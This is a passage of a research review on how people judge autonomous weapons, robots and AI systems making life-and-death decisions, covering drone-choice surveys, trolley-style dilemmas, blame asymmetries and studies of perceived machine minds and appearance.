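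There is little other evidence on this question. Lushenko (2025) points out in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that campaigners and scholars often claim that remote and autonomous weapons win public support by making their targets seem less human, but that researchers had not tested the claim. In earlier experiments on American drone strikes, he and his coauthors varied the target's skin colour, location, sex and gender role. None of these details raised support, which was highest among people who read none of them.

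If that pattern holds for autonomous weapons, people who read only about "insurgents" in a village may accept a strike more readily than people who know something about the men in the camp. That might not change which drone they prefer, because both drones have the same targets. Lushenko and his colleagues have since run an experiment in the United States and Israel that varies how a target is presented, in words or pictures, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. This could show whether machine control matters more when the target is presented as an individual.

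### The same question in four countries

All the drone-choice results come from Americans who take surveys on the website Prolific. The researchers used quotas for gender and party, but 63% of participants had a university degree, compared with 48% of American adults. The enemy in the experiments was a terrorist group, which might have made people unusually willing to use any weapon available.

To address both limits, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the experiment in *Mind over Metal* (February 2026) in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, using scenarios with terrorist and state enemies. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The kind of enemy made no significant difference, and people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets.

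Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than respondents in the other three countries. This matches the nine-country survey of early 2026, in which the Chinese public was among the most favourable to military AI. It fits less well with the 2018 Ipsos poll, in which 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, more than in the United States (52%) or Brazil (46%).

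Part of the explanation is that Chinese respondents in 2018 were less often undecided than Americans. More of them were in favour (32% to 24%), but more were also opposed, so the poll does not clearly show which country was more supportive. Brazil is harder to explain, because it had more supporters and fewer opponents than China. Opinion may have changed since then, or people may answer differently when given a scenario.

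Chinese respondents were more supportive, but they reacted to the risk of misidentification much as Germans and Americans did, which is the more important finding. If they had been more supportive because they cared less about civilians, information about that risk should have moved them less. Differences in average national support are therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a more accurate machine.

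### Weapon type against casualties

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 survey in which 1,046 American adults judged hypothetical military strikes. The strikes varied at random in expected civilian deaths, expected effectiveness and type of weapon. None of the weapons was autonomous, but the study is useful here because it separates aversion to a weapon from aversion to the deaths it causes, which the drone experiments also have to do.

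Expected civilian deaths had the largest effect on support for a strike. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favoured strikes with fewer casualties even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. The kind of weapon also mattered, even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Cyber attacks were the most popular, followed by conventional strikes and cluster munitions, then chemical, biological and finally nuclear weapons. Respondents often preferred a more acceptable weapon to a less acceptable one that would kill fewer people.

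Some Americans would therefore accept additional deaths to avoid a weapon they find abhorrent, just as a third of participants in the drone experiment accepted a greater risk to civilians to keep a human pilot. In both cases, participants may not have believed what they were told about the harm to civilians. Someone who reads that a nuclear strike will kill only a few civilians may assume that it will kill many more. Allison and colleagues recognise that people infer other characteristics from a weapon's type, and argue that most people know too little about particular weapons to judge them except by category.

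The results do not show where autonomous weapons would rank. An autonomous drone can fire the same missile as a remote-controlled one, so a future study would do better to treat machine control as a separate feature that any strike might have. Respondents could then compare, for example, an autonomous conventional strike with a human-controlled strike using cluster munitions. The high rating for cyber attacks suggests that Americans do not reject a weapon just because it is new or runs on software.

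*Algorithmic Aversion?* warns that limits on autonomous weapons may not last. It predicts that the public will support the weapons if they become better than humans at distinguishing targets. It advises campaigners to combine arguments about accidents, which better technology could overturn, with arguments that automated killing is wrong in itself.

The prediction goes beyond what the experiment tested. Participants had to choose one of two drones for an attack even if they wanted neither, so choosing the safer one does not show that they wanted armies to have both. They also saw only one set of figures, which nobody disputed, whereas a government might regard the autonomous drone as more accurate while its opponents disputed the figures.

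A ban on autonomous weapons might itself change public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see breaking a law as wrong apart from any harm it does. Nearly every country has joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and Americans strongly dislike both. The link between treaties and opinion is loose, since Americans dislike nuclear weapons even more, and the United States has rejected the treaty banning those. Rosendorf and his colleagues measured people's willingness to trade human control for accuracy in 2022, when no treaty banned autonomous weapons. If a treaty can help make a weapon shameful, their results may overstate what people would accept under a ban.

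## Experiments that give a human and a machine the same moral dilemma

Participants in the drone experiments chose between a pilot and a program before either had acted. In other experiments, psychologists tell people what a human or a machine did in a moral dilemma and ask them to judge it. The options and the lives at stake are the same in every version of the story, and only the decision-maker changes. The researchers assign the versions at random, and most participants see only one.

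This design sets aside whether machines make more mistakes, since the human and the machine know the same facts and do the same thing. It also separates judgments that poll questions tend to merge. Before participants learn what happened, they can say what the decision-maker should do or is permitted to do. Afterwards, they can say whether the decision was wrong and how much blame the decision-maker deserves. Those last two judgments can differ. For example, someone might think a surgeon made the wrong choice in an emergency but hardly blame her.

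### A missile strike that may kill a child

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) takes its dilemma from the 2016 film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to launch a missile at terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the area it would hit. The strike could kill the child, but the bombing might go ahead without it. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but the final decision falls to either a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. The researchers first reported their three studies in 2017, years before most people had used capable AI, and later expanded that report into this book chapter.

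The first study had 720 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Overall, only 22% called the decision they read about morally wrong. But participants condemned the pilot more often for cancelling (26%) than for launching (15%), and condemned the two machines, taken together, more often for launching (28%) than for cancelling (20%).

Blame followed the same pattern. Participants judged the drone and the AI alike, and blamed them roughly equally for cancelling and for launching. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between blame for cancelling and blame for launching was about 14 points wider for the pilot than for the machines, a small effect of 0.22 standard deviations.

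People might have blamed the pilot more because they think a human has a stronger duty to stop the terrorists, or because they expect the same of humans and machines but accept different excuses. The researchers therefore asked participants in the next two studies (549 and 556 people) what the decision-maker should do before telling them what it did. About 83% wanted the pilot to launch, 83% wanted the AI to and 80% wanted the drone to, and chance could easily account for the difference. Yet when participants in the second study learned what had happened, they again blamed the pilot more than the AI for cancelling.

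Malle and colleagues concluded that the excuses available for the pilot and the machines differed. A pilot who cancels the strike goes against a decision his superiors approved, while one who launches it can say he followed that decision. Participants may have seen the machines as outside the chain of command, so neither consideration would apply to them.

In the third study, the researchers tried to make the drone seem less independent and the pilot more independent. When they called the drone "autonomous" only at its first mention, the asymmetry in blame was too small to distinguish from chance. Some participants read about a pilot who checks with the commanders and receives full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the pilot with full authority got only 8.5 points more.

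Both results fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. The asymmetry was 0.11 standard deviations in the third study and 0.22 in the first, and with about 500 people in each analysis, the two could easily differ by chance. This comparison therefore doesn't show that removing a word changed anyone's judgment. The contrast between the two pilots is a little stronger as evidence, though a difference that large would turn up about seven times in a hundred if authority had no effect.

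### The participants who would not judge a machine

These results exclude 29% of the participants who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, because they did not accept that a machine could be a moral decision-maker. Participants explained their answer after each judgment, and the researchers identified these people by searching the explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" or "doesn't have a moral compass".

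Malle and colleagues defend the exclusions by saying that most of these people gave the machine little or no blame whatever it did. Including them would lower the machines' average blame, but the researchers think it would not affect the comparison between cancelling and launching. This is a fair defence of the main result, since someone who assigns zero blame in both cases adds nothing to the gap.

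It does not protect the comparison of blame between decision-makers. Among the remaining participants, the pilot got slightly less blame for launching than the machines did. If half the people who read about the drone gave it almost no blame, putting them back in the analysis could easily reverse that finding.

The exclusions also weaken the random assignment. Nearly everyone who read about the pilot stayed in the analysis, but only about half of those who read about the drone did. People willing to blame a drone may think differently about war or duty than other people do. Participants also wrote their explanations after learning what the machine had done, so some may have objected to a machine making the decision because they disliked the decision itself.

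The asymmetry therefore applies only to people who already accept the idea of a moral machine. People who reject that idea are at least as relevant to a debate about autonomous weapons. Their refusal matches Sparrow's premise that a weapon is not a moral agent, and it leaves open which people they would blame instead.

Whether people refuse to treat a machine as a moral agent depends on the question they are asked as well as on the machine. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that fewer than 5% of participants in one experiment questioned a robot's moral standing when explaining what it was permitted to do, but 18% did so when explaining how much blame it deserved. People evidently find it easier to set rules for a machine than to blame it for breaking them.

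### The runaway mine train

The strike studies followed earlier work on a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) sets the dilemma in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot sees that a train without brakes is about to crash and kill the four miners aboard. Switching the train onto a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there.

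People judged the robot less harshly than the human for making the sacrifice. In one of the 2015 experiments, 49% called the sacrifice wrong when the human made it and 13% when the robot did, according to Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*. Doing nothing was called wrong by 15% for the human and 30% for the robot. The original paper's subtitle states that people "apply different moral norms" to humans and robots.

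Later work has not supported that conclusion. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the other 2015 experiment, which had 127 participants, and found that 73.5% considered the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that chance could easily produce. They add that unpublished American replications found no difference in norms. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), thirteen studies that Malle and coauthors published in 2025 found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in these dilemmas but blame robots more for doing nothing.

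Komatsu did not find this pattern of blame in an earlier Japanese study that used a translation of the mine story. That study's methods differed from the original's in several ways, so the three researchers ran two closer replications, which they presented in March 2021. The first recruited Japanese adults online. The second compared Japanese students with Americans from Mechanical Turk and changed the story so that saving the four miners meant opening a chute through which another worker would fall to his death.

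| Average blame, 0–100 | Human makes the sacrifice | Robot makes the sacrifice | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015, United States | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38 | 36 | 22 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and United States | 41 | 42 | 14 | 24 |

The robot's 20-point advantage when it makes the sacrifice appears only in the first row. The extra blame for a robot that does nothing appears in all three rows, but shrinks from 17 points to eight or nine. In the last experiment, this extra blame was not clear among the American participants alone, perhaps because there were fewer of them. It was strongest, at almost 17 points, among participants of both nationalities who had considered the sacrifice permissible, and so had the most reason to see doing nothing as a failure.

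Culture had more influence on what people would permit. In the chute version, 51% of Japanese participants would allow the robot to make the sacrifice and 40% would allow the human to, while Americans gave similar answers for both (55% for the robot and 57% for the human). Japanese participants were also less likely than Americans to reject the robot as a target of moral judgment.

Malle and Scheutz (2021) attribute the difference in blame to imagination. In their account, people forgive a human who cannot bring himself to send a train towards a man who will die, because they can picture how hard that would be, but they do not excuse a robot because they cannot picture what the decision is like for it.

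This account is plausible, but it has to explain why participants forgave the human more readily than the machine for holding back in the mine, yet blamed the human more for holding back in the strike. Malle and his coauthors can reconcile these results by pointing to the commanders' approval, which gives the pilot an excuse for launching and takes away one for cancelling. However, an explanation that can fit either result after the fact needs a test that could contradict it. The case of the pilot with full authority was such a test, but its result was only suggestive.

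### How much the details of the story matter

Small changes to the mine story can remove the difference in how people judge the human and the machine. In the original, the lone miner's death is a side effect of saving the others. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that the train slows down because it hits him, which makes him the means of saving them. Among 199 participants, 36% said it was wrong to sacrifice him and 16% said it was wrong to do nothing. Neither these judgments nor blame differed between the human and the robot.

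The researchers admit that the rewriting may not be the reason. The new text also stressed that the four miners "can be saved" and "would survive", and describing a choice in terms of lives saved can change how people judge it. Each of the four groups had only about 50 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Chen and Xie also cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu that found nearly the reverse. When the victim was used as a means, fewer people said that a human should make the sacrifice than said that a robot should.

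Scheutz and Malle also had each participant judge both decision-makers, one after the other. When the robot came first, 33% called its sacrifice wrong, compared with 24% when the human came first. The share who called it wrong for the human to do nothing shifted even more, from 14% when the human came first to 35% when the robot did. The researchers suggest that doing nothing looks more like passive machine behaviour to someone who has just read about a machine. People who compare a human with a machine may therefore judge both differently from people who consider only one.

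*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, February 2023) compared two classic versions of the trolley problem in three experiments with 626 people. When an AI program rather than a railway worker controlled the switch, students gave it more blame (44 points against 32), but they did not consider its behaviour any less permissible. So this study too found that people blamed the human and the machine differently while holding them to the same rules, but here the machine got more blame whether or not it diverted the trolley.

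In the other version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge in front of it. Students strongly disapproved of pushing and judged the human and the AI similarly. Zhang and colleagues think the act provokes an emotional reaction that keeps people from thinking much about who did it. Students may also have struggled to picture an "artificial intelligence program" pushing anyone, because it had no body in the story.

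According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, the evidence is mixed on whether people judge machines more or less harshly than humans, and the results depend strongly on context.

### Whether people want machines to follow different rules

The early mine results supported the idea that people want machines to be utilitarian, saving as many lives as possible even if that means sacrificing someone. Malle and colleagues explicitly rejected this idea for the strike, because participants wanted the same decision from humans and machines. Recent work suggests that when people do expect something different from machines, they don't always expect them to be more utilitarian.

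Kneer and Viehoff call such a difference a "value fork" in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025). According to Chen and Xie's summary, the study asked about sharing out scarce resources and found that people wanted an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit more often than they wanted a human to. A hospital with too few ventilators, for example, might have to choose between giving every patient an equal chance and treating those most likely to survive. Kneer and Viehoff did not expect a fork in ordinary trolley problems, where most people favour saving the larger number whoever decides.

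*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people in total, in which a rescuer could save either one innocent accident victim or two people who had caused the accident. Doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. According to the article, people expect robots to be utilitarian specifically when the alternative is to do nothing. If so, people may want the robot in the mine to intervene rather than to maximise the number of lives saved.

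Chen and Xie used the mine dilemma again on 21–23 August 2025 with 1,002 American adults, many of whom used AI regularly. They asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen, and they kept everyone's answers, including those of people who objected to robots making such decisions.

| What participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverting the train | 71% | 73% |
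| A robot diverting the train | 71% | 79% |
| The same robot, with a statement that the company's engineers programmed it | 62% | 68% |
| The engineers programming the robot to divert the train | 63% | 65% |

In the first two rows, people apply much the same rules to a human and a robot, since the six-point difference in the last column could be due to chance. But approval of the robot fell by 9 or 10 points when the text mentioned its programmers, even though readers could already have inferred that someone had programmed it. There is weaker evidence that people hold the programmed robot to a stricter rule than the repairman, because the five-point gap in the last column is not statistically significant.

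Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that the repairman makes a single tragic exception, while engineers who program the same choice into a robot set a policy for every future accident. The other is that mentioning the engineers may remind people that someone decided to leave such choices to a machine. Participants' written comments give the second explanation mixed support. Among people judging the robot, 12% objected to robots making life-or-death decisions when the text mentioned the engineers, compared with 8% when it did not. But only 6% of those judging the engineers raised this objection, although their text mentioned the engineers too. A language model sorted the comments, and the researchers treat that analysis as exploratory.

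Another 89 people, about 9% of the sample, said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. These two judgments can be consistent, since someone can think an act is wrong and still accept it to save more lives. Pollsters who ask only whether a machine's decision is acceptable would miss this view.

### Dilemmas on the road

Self-driving cars make the trolley problem more familiar, since most adults know what it is like to be in traffic. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran two experiments in which either a human driver or an AI had to decide who would die. In the first, 254 people read about a choice between one pedestrian and two. Their average age was 25, and over half reported some experience with fully self-driving vehicles. In the second, 269 people read about a dilemma in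 which the driver might die.

In both experiments, participants preferred to leave the decision to the human driver, and they generally preferred the utilitarian choice. This is further evidence that people can want an outcome without wanting a machine to bring it about. The participants' reported experience with the technology had not made them comfortable with it in this role.

Dong and colleagues also asked participants how permissible the decision was before and after they learned the outcome. When the driver's life was at stake, approval was more likely to fall if the driver was human. People may have expected more of the human and been more disappointed, or the human's rating may have had further to fall because it started higher. Either way, people who prefer human control may not still approve once they see what the human has done.

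Judgments also depend on the role people imagine themselves in. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and coauthors, which found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them. For themselves, they preferred cars that protected passengers at all costs. The mine and strike studies put every participant in the position of a bystander. A soldier serving alongside an autonomous weapon, or a villager living where one is used, might judge it differently.

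Findings on ordinary crashes, in which nobody chooses who will be hurt, are also mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which people blamed the automation more.

### What the stories leave out

None of these scenarios raises what people fear most about an autonomous weapon, that it will misidentify its target. The repair robot "recognizes" exactly who will live and who will die. The drone strike involves some risk, but participants have no reason to wonder whether the drone has mistaken a wedding for a terrorist meeting. Real systems work with probabilities, and showing this to people may change their judgments. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* describes earlier research in which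 people who were new to a dilemma blamed a robot more if it expressed uncertainty. Experiments that leave out this uncertainty could understate how harshly people would judge a real machine.

The stories also end after a single decision. A repairman may face such a choice once in a lifetime, but an army can copy the same software into thousands of drones. People who find a rule defensible in one case may judge it differently if they know it will be applied every week, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Chen and Xie's scenario about engineers comes closest to describing such a rule, but the text left out how many robots would follow it and how often.

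Institutions are mostly missing from these stories too. The mine story mentions no one who decided to buy the robot, tested it or will hold an inquiry after the crash. The strike story does include commanders, and giving the pilot full authority reduced the extra blame for cancelling by more than 11 points. If that result holds, a sentence about who authorised a decision can matter nearly as much as whether a human or a machine made it.

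Above all, participants had to take it as given that the machine was already in charge. More than 80% wanted the AI to launch the missile, but they may not have wanted an AI to have that power, and most Americans oppose giving it that power in polls. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked more directly who should decide, and found that people were averse to machines making military, medical, legal and driving decisions. They attribute this partly to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. The aversion remained even when the machine's decision turned out well.

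## Experiments on how human-like a machine seems

Bigman and Gray trace the aversion to machine decision-makers to two capacities people look for in a mind: *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and *experience*, the capacity to feel emotions such as fear and sensations such as pain. The distinction comes from a 2007 study in which people rated the minds of 13 characters, including a robot. According to *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a later study of robots made of edible gelatin, participants in the 2007 study rated the robot below an adult human on both capacities, especially experience.

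Agency and experience could each affect whether people let a machine decide. A machine without agency cannot weigh options or foresee consequences. A machine with agency but no experience could do both but would feel nothing for the person it was about to kill, and philosophers since Hume have argued that moral judgment needs feeling as well as reason.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, apply similar reasoning to blame. It makes sense to hold something with agency responsible because it could have foreseen the harm and acted differently. Experience may matter because only something that can feel can show remorse or suffer a punishment. People might therefore be more willing to accept a machine as a decision-maker if it seems more human, but also more likely to blame it.

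### Who may decide

Bigman and Gray published *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* in August 2018, so their participants had not used capable AI. They recruited Americans and Canadians through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each person to read about a human or a machine. Participants said whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to make the decision, whether the decision-maker should make it, and whether the decision-maker should be forbidden from making it. Bigman and Gray averaged the three answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

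| Decision | People | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, average of a good and a bad outcome | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

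These differences are large by the standards of psychology, mostly between 0.8 and 1.6 standard deviations. The smallest was 0.6, for the successful surgery.

In the surgery story, an operation could save a boy from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. In the strike story, a colonel or a computer fired a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. The missile either missed him and killed four children on their way to school, or killed him and slightly injured a few civilians. Good outcomes raised approval of both the human and the computer, but approval of the human remained much higher. The computer whose operation cured the boy received about the same approval as the doctor whose operation had killed him in the earlier experiment.

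Some of the stories favoured the human. In the failed surgery and the failed strike, participants read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the computer was "totally lacking" in it. Bigman and Gray repeated the failed strike with another 243 people, without those descriptions, and the gap shrank only from 1.3 points to 1.1. The parole story was less balanced, because it compared a general-purpose government computer with a panel of legal and mental health experts and told participants that parole depends partly on victims' emotional testimony. Some people may have objected to the computer's lack of expertise.

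### Whether a missing mind explains the aversion

Participants also rated the decision-maker's mind from 1 to 5. In the parole experiment, the computer scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the panel scored 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray then estimated how large the gap in permissibility would be if people attributed equal minds to the human and the machine. For parole, the gap fell from 1.6 points to about 0.6. For the failed surgery and the failed strike, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

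These estimates are less conclusive than they look because they depend on a hypothetical machine that can feel, and hardly any participants thought the computers could. Any other difference between people and computers, such as people's ability to answer to a court, could produce much the same statistics.

People may also have adjusted how much mind they attributed to the decision-maker to fit their view of the decision. In the strike experiment with two outcomes, they attributed more when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although nothing else in the story had changed.

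Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the decision-maker was always human. Bigman and Gray told 485 people about a colonel who ordered a risky drone strike, and randomly varied whether he had high or low agency and high or low experience. The colonel scored 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. People therefore seem to care about both capacities. But even the unfeeling colonel scored well above the computer's 1.90 in the earlier strike experiment. Comparing scores from different experiments is rough, but the gap suggests that machines have other disadvantages.

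In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) objects that people's aversion to machines making moral decisions is selective. In one study he describes, people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision by a machine. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. If people thought machines had the wrong kind of mind for any moral decision, they should have objected to the disobedient robot too. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they tested only dilemmas of life, death and liberty, so people may be just as averse to machines making nonmoral decisions.

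Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test with different dilemmas. Students in their trolley experiment blamed an AI more than a railway worker and rated its behaviour as less moral (53 out of 100, against 62 for the worker). The students were judging what the AI did, whereas Bigman and Gray had asked whether it should be in charge at all.

Even some experts have similar misgivings about machines without feelings. For *'That's just weird'*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 specialists in self-driving cars between March 2022 and July 2023, most of whom had helped to develop the vehicles. Some objected to cars making life-and-death choices because they lack "gut feeling, emotion, or empathy". Others preferred the machine, some only if they could find out how it reached its decisions. Sixteen doubted that the car really decides anything, so for them the question of whether it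 has the right kind of mind hardly arises. Several of the sixteen said that the car's designers make the decisions.

### Attempts to reduce the aversion

People were most willing to involve a machine when a human had the final say. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the boy's surgery, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose the computer.

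Trying to make the machine seem able to feel was less successful. In another experiment, 240 people heard a recording of the medical computer saying either in a flat voice that it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, still near the bottom of the scale. Permissibility rose from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

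Further analysis suggested that two effects had cancelled each other out. People who attributed more mind to the computer found it more acceptable, but something else about the expressive version made it less acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that people found a machine with feelings creepy. They regard the experiment as inconclusive. It was also a weak test, because few participants believed that the computer could feel.

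Expertise mattered a great deal when people could compare the doctor and the computer directly. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between the two. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95%. This closely resembles the drone experiments, in which most participants switched to the autonomous drone once it was safer for civilians.

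The advantage almost disappeared when another 482 people each read about only one decision-maker. Everyone was told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, which gave them a standard of comparison. Even so, the computer was not significantly more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with a 75% rate. The average doctor still scored higher than the expert computer (2.94 versus 2.63), but the difference could be due to chance.

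The two versions measured different things, since someone can choose the computer over the alternative and still think it should not be deciding. But the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the drone results. Those participants compared two weapons directly, while people who read about an autonomous weapon in the news may not be shown a human alternative. The weapon's accuracy might then persuade far fewer of them.

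### Robots that look mechanical or human

Bigman and Gray's suspicion about creepiness refers to the *uncanny valley*. People tend to like robots that clearly look like robots but find ones that look almost human unsettling. If the same happens with moral decisions, making a machine more human-like could make it less acceptable.

In 2016, Malle and coauthors tested the effect of appearance using drawings of mechanical and humanoid robots in a trolley problem with a switch. According to Laakasuo's summary, people in two of the three studies blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person to save several. This pattern did not appear for the humanoid robot, which people blamed much as they blamed a human. A human-like appearance thus seems to have changed what people blamed the robot for, though not necessarily how much they blamed it overall.

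In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) directly tested for an uncanny valley in moral judgments. They showed each of 150 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, one of four pictures: a man, Honda's plainly mechanical Asimo robot, the android from the film *I, Robot*, or a blend of that android with a human face. Participants then read three dilemmas in which the pictured character either sacrificed someone to save others or refused to, and rated how moral the decision was. They rated the decisions of the two human-like machines as less moral than those of the man and Asimo.

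In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception of the morality*, Laakasuo concluded that people do not find the idea of robots making moral decisions strange, since they judged the traditional robot, Asimo, much as they judged the man. This does not contradict Bigman and Gray, because participants rated a decision, not the machine's right to make it. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between Asimo and the man, because fewer than 40 people saw each picture.

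In a later experiment, published in November 2023, Laakasuo showed 624 people photographs of a human or one of four real robots. When the character sacrificed someone, people judged the two creepiest robots more harshly than the human and a more likeable robot. When the character refused, the creepy robots got the higher ratings. Averaged over both decisions, appearance made no significant difference. Laakasuo's registered predictions did not include the reversal, and both patterns were only just statistically significant, so they need repeating.

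The results also fit poorly with the idea that a more human mind makes a machine more acceptable. A mechanical-looking robot contributed most to the pattern, and controlling for perceived mind hardly changed it. People rated the most human-like android nearly as high as the human on perceived mind, but even before reading about any decision, they considered it the least moral of the five. Laakasuo suggests that acceptance depends on whether a decision matches what people expect from a robot with that appearance.

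Unrealistic pictures may have no effect. In a second experiment with 221 library visitors, Laakasuo used computer-generated faces ranging from human to robot, and neither the face nor the decision made a significant difference. The 2016 study used drawings, so it is also harder to compare with his.

Most armed drones have no face, so the uncanny valley may have little bearing on them. A drone can still seem to have a mind because of what it does or how people describe it.

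### Blame for machines that seem capable

*We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (World Economic Forum, 2019) describes a study in which researchers showed 164 people several workplace scenes. Participants tended to blame a robot for an accident only if they believed it was autonomous. In *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), Bigman, Waytz and colleagues predicted that people would hold robots more responsible as the robots became more autonomous, and that a robot's awareness, intention, free will and human-likeness would all affect the judgment.

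By September 2023, Dawtry and Callan had tested whether a label alone could have this effect. They wrote 24 short stories about accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impales the shoulder of a factory worker making repairs. Each participant read eight stories, with the device labelled an "autonomous robot" in four and a "machine" in the other four. The two versions of each story were otherwise identical.

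The robot label raised blame by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, both in the original experiment with 145 people and in a repeat with 143. It raised perceived agency by a similar amount, which statistically accounted for about half of the extra blame. Perceived experience stayed close to the minimum under either label, so people evidently can blame a machine without thinking it can feel.

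Carpenter, by contrast, had found that labels made almost no difference to opposition. But both of her labels referred to autonomous weapons, whereas Dawtry and Callan's "machine" did not imply autonomy.

In a third experiment, Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot that takes part in a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. Its machine gun goes off in unclear circumstances, and the soldiers find two dead men and a wounded girl, who later dies. Some participants read that the robot had advanced sensors and navigation, and others read that it had simpler ones.

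| Who participants blamed for the girl's death (1–7) | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| The commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| The operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more sophisticated robot got more blame, by a third of a standard deviation. But its average rating of 3.53 was still below the middle of the scale, so the average participant leaned towards saying that even the advanced robot was not to blame. The officer and the operator got far more blame than the robot in both versions, and the robot's abilities did not significantly change how much.

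*Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a press release from the University of Essex, gives a misleading impression of this experiment. Both robots were humanoid, so the result does not show that looking like the Terminator increases blame. Dawtry's warning in the release that robots "simply made to appear" more sophisticated are more likely to be blamed is better supported, since the labels alone had this effect in the other two experiments.

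It is less certain that agency caused the extra blame for the girl's death. The advanced robot was also described as having less human supervision, and people may have blamed it more for that reason. They might also have expected a robot with better sensors to recognise a girl, and so held it to a higher standard of performance without necessarily seeing it as a moral agent.

The type of agent may matter less than whether it violated a norm. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human or a machine either followed or violated a norm. Violations increased blame by about as much for machines as for humans. In the raid in Dawtry and Callan's study, by contrast, nobody knew exactly why the gun had gone off, so participants' impressions of the robot had more room to influence their judgments.

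### People who are used to talking with machines

In most of these experiments, participants could only read about the machines or see a picture of them. Many people now talk with AI systems that express sympathy and describe feelings, much as Bigman and Gray's expressive computer did. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, published in 2026, examines how this kind of human-likeness affects intimacy and trust. It argues that agency fits easily with people's idea of a machine, because machines are made to plan and calculate, but that experience does not, because people regard feeling as a defining feature of humanity.

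If that is right, using conversational AI every day could easily persuade people that machines can think, while they still find claims that machines can feel suspect or unsettling. People would then blame machines more often, since blame seems to depend mainly on perceived agency. Whether they would also become more willing to let machines make lethal or high-stakes decisions is harder to predict, because people also want a decision-maker who can feel.

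*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024) reports experiments with simple money games, one varying how human-like a bot looked and another varying how its mind was described. People were more generous to bots that seemed able to feel, and more trusting of bots that seemed able to think and plan. Trusting a bot with money is more like letting it make a decision than giving it money is, so this is some evidence that people would rather delegate to a machine that seems able to think than to one that seems able to feel. But misplaced trust in these games harms only the player who trusted the bot, so the result may not extend to lethal decisions.

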